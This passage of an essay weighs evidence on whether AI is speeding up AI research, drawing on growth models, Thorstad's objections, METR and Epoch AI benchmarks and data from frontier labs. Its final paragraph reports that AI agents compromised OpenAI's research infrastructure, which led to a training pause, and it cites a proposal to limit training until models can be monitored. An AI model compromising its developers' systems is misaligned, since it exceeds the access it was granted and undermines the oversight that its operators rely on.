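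The third sign was that the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer "crippling shortages" of scientists and engineers. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so machines now do some of the work for which laboratories once had to hire people. But Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and companies do not make such offers when good researchers are easy to find. Mathematics now has too few experts to read proofs as fast as they arrive.

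Vinge had also said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Something like this happened to single processors, whose clock speeds have risen little since about 2005. Total performance kept climbing because engineers ran many processors in parallel, which suited neural networks very well. An observer who watched only clock speeds might have concluded in 2006 that the singularity would not happen, but the first of the 1998 signs became visible six years later.

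## Looking for a break in AI progress, 2021 to 2026

Vinge's three signs are indirect evidence, because all of them could appear without machines designing their successors. Good's argument suggests a more direct test. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research and speed it up, each doubling of AI capability should take less time than the one before. Economists have since worked out the conditions under which this would happen, and in 2025 and 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators began trying to measure it.

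### When doubling times shrink

Economists who study growth often treat technology as a quantity, A, that research increases. One common model, leaving out constants, is:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × L^λ

Here L is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow twice as fast, but λ is probably lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

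While people do the research, research effort depends on the number of researchers. If that number grows by n per cent a year, technology settles into ordinary exponential growth of about λn/β per cent a year. If technology grew faster than that, new ideas would become harder to find more quickly than the added researchers could make up for.

AI could supply the effort itself. Suppose that L rises in step with A, so that technology twice as good does twice as much research. Putting A in place of L gives:

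growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, growth speeds up as technology improves, and A becomes infinite on a finite date. Economists call such growth explosive. If β exceeds λ, growth slows. When λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. When λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Moravec found the same threshold in his argument with Kurzweil, though he used different symbols. The table shows how many years the doublings take if the first one takes a year.

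| Number of doublings | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20.2 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 100.9 |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 | never | never |

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times its present rate, before 2100. He relied on Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which he thought had broken around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. If AI systems could do people's work, extra output could pay for more AI systems, and the loop would close again.

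Davidson's second argument does not depend on research. If machines can replace workers, more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models and similarly found that automating all production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone. An economic explosion could therefore come from factories that copy themselves, whereas Good and Vinge described machines that design smarter machines.

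The experts in the survey Davidson consulted disagreed with him. All of them were 90 per cent confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. But they were shown only twentieth-century growth rates and were not asked about explosive growth, so their answers may be weak evidence of what they would think of his mechanism. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was plausible too, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth falls.

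The 2021 study treated technology as one thing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divided it into sectors whose discoveries help one another, as better software helps engineers design chips. They also included a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth is explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

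A made-up example shows why the combination matters. Suppose λ is 0.8 times β in software research. If doubling the quality of software only doubles research effort, the condition fails, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if each doubling also brings in enough revenue to raise effort by a further 41 per cent, which is half a doubling, effort rises by one and a half doublings in total. Growth is then explosive, because 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2, which is greater than 1.

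In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, meaning that the model's output becomes infinite. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and counts the six years from that point, so the figure is not a forecast of when software research will be fully automated. The research group Forethought put the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

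### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued that supporters of the hypothesis had not justified the growth it requires. He took the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A claim that strong needs strong evidence, and he thought Chalmers and Bostrom had mostly assumed sustained, accelerating growth instead of establishing it.

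One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) had calculated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growth model already includes this effect as β, which measures how much harder ideas become, so the objection succeeds only if β is larger than λ. The figures for chips imply that λ is about five times β. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. Progress stayed steady, so 4.2 doublings of effort were enough to offset the difficulty added by 21 doublings of technology.

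So if better chips could do all the research on chips, progress in chips would be explosive. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply that β is about three times λ, so the economy falls far short of the condition unless the loops between sectors and the extra money for research make up the difference. AI software has too short a record for a confident estimate. Forethought's even odds seem about right to me as an expression of that uncertainty, though not as a measurement.

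Thorstad's second reason is that research has bottlenecks. Suppose AI does half the work of a project instantly. The other half takes as long as before, so the project goes only twice as fast. The limit is a tenfold speedup if AI does 90 per cent of the work, and a hundredfold speedup if it does 99 per cent. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion in their model if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is about how long it will take to automate the last few tasks, and neither side has data on that yet.

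He also pointed to physical limits on chips. These limits matter less if most progress comes from other sources. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

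Even if β exceeds λ, the change could still be large. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.2, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Technology that had been doubling once a year starts to grow ten times as fast. The pace then falls with every doubling, but it returns to one doubling a year only after technology has improved 100,000-fold. That takes about six and a half years, compared with nearly 17 at the old pace. A forecaster could easily mistake the first two or three of those years for an explosion.

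Thorstad could answer that technology 100,000 times better may be nowhere near 100,000 times more intelligent. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements, much as in Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint. The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the unit, and intelligence has no agreed unit.

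### What the benchmarks show

The nonprofit evaluator METR tried to get round this by measuring AI in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measured length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

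METR revised the measure in early 2026, adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones. On the revised figures, the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, so the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to three and a half. But METR (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so there was little to test the best models on. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

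The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. It rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, much as chess websites rate both players and puzzles. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or by 6 if "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are left out. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October.

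Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and then checked how well it predicted the next six months, which is a much fairer test than checking how closely it matches the data used to fit it. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for models without reasoning.

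Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth, and the best fit was a switch from one exponential to a faster one. Several curves that keep bending upwards fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

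The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models much for such conditions. The other three measures, which did show acceleration, consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically. The acceleration may therefore be real but not extend to other kinds of tasks.

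It also came too early to be good evidence of self-improvement, because AI agents did very little AI research in 2024. A new training method worked well, which is closer to the NASA engineer Marc Millis's picture of one S-curve taking over from another than to Good's intelligence explosion.

Gregory Lewis raises a deeper difficulty in *General capability*, a 2026 forum post. The size of a point on Epoch AI's index depends on the assumptions of its statistical model, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Stretching such a scale can turn a straight line into a curve. Lewis adds that the index and METR's horizon may have sped up together in 2024 because they share a flaw in measurement. If so, METR's horizon does not confirm the speed-up in the index.

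Hours are a more natural unit, but a time horizon measured in hours can be infinite even when ability is finite. A good team with enough time can finish almost any feasible project, so there may be no project length at which its success rate falls below half. If models become reliable enough at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, their time horizon could follow a hyperbola to infinity while their other abilities improved at an ordinary pace.

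### Inside the companies

Public benchmarks cannot show whether AI caused the improvement, so METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, where they saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If that means 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

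This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is fragile. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

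Much of the evidence for a break depends on one model, Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested it in April 2026, it scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that, with this score included, growth rises 1.86-fold if the faster period begins with Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6.

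Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested at the time that the jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's evaluators were later confident that the simplest version of this explanation, faster growth in training compute, did not account for the acceleration. They had also seen no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted their chart and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted it quite well.

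OpenAI has published more about the work itself. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by the staff, though a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 46 per cent of shorter tasks in October, double the rate in March. The success rate varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

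None of these figures measures the rate of progress. Researchers ran more experiments in 2026, for example, but they also had more computing power. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. This is Thorstad's bottleneck, which OpenAI is trying to get past.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It adds that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive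 self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, as chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep theirs. AI would then be a major cause of the progress without speeding it up. But the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion in an interview.

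The companies' data also fall far short of some forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80 per cent of the time with projections of METR's trend. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Those in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, were more than 110 times too long for both. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged from METR's visit to Anthropic that events were several months ahead of the same scenario. Mowshowitz was looking at how fast models improve on well-specified tests, whereas Naam was looking at how reliably they do messy real work.

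Kaplan offered pretraining loss as a measure that does not depend on benchmarks or tasks. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. He published Anthropic's curve in December, a month after OpenAI published its own. But loss is a poor way to detect an explosion, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that Epoch AI links to the acceleration of 2024. Loss must also flatten out eventually, however capable models become, because no model can predict text perfectly.

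### A steeper line or a hyperbola

If METR is right that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed in October 2025, that could be a one-off change to a faster exponential or the beginning of a hyperbola. A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell them apart. Before the change, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year, which is treated here as one doubling of A for illustration. The table compares a steady 1.9 doublings a year with a hyperbola that has λ − β = 0.2 and the same number of doublings in the first year.

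| Months since October 2025 | Points gained, faster exponential | Points gained, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| 12 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 18 | 44.2 | 47.7 |
| 24 | 58.9 | 69.6 |
| 36 | 88.4 | 132.7 |
| 52 | about 127 | infinite |

During the first year, the curves are never more than one point apart, which is less than the 1.6 or 1.7 points between pairs of models on METR's chart that dprkay takes to be versions of the same model. Twelve months of such data therefore could not show which curve Anthropic is on. By October 2027 the gap would be about 11 points, which should be visible, and the hyperbola would reach its singularity a little over two years later.

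After a one-off change, the growth rate stays at its new level, while on this hyperbola it rises by another 15 per cent with every doubling. The most useful observation for telling the two curves apart would therefore be a second acceleration, with no new training method or unusual rise in computing power to explain it.

Better records of research effort would help even more, because they would let economists estimate λ and β directly instead of guessing them from the shape of a curve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide up their computing power, and how well they oversee their agents. If several companies did so, researchers could check whether those that hand more work to AI speed up more. They could also look for progress that keeps accelerating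 while a company's computing power stays flat, which would be a sign of a software loop.

Deliberate restraint by AI companies could confound the experiment. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its chief scientist has proposed that laboratories agree not to train models past certain levels of loss until they can monitor them well enough. If companies adopt such limits, the curves will flatten whether or not λ exceeds β.
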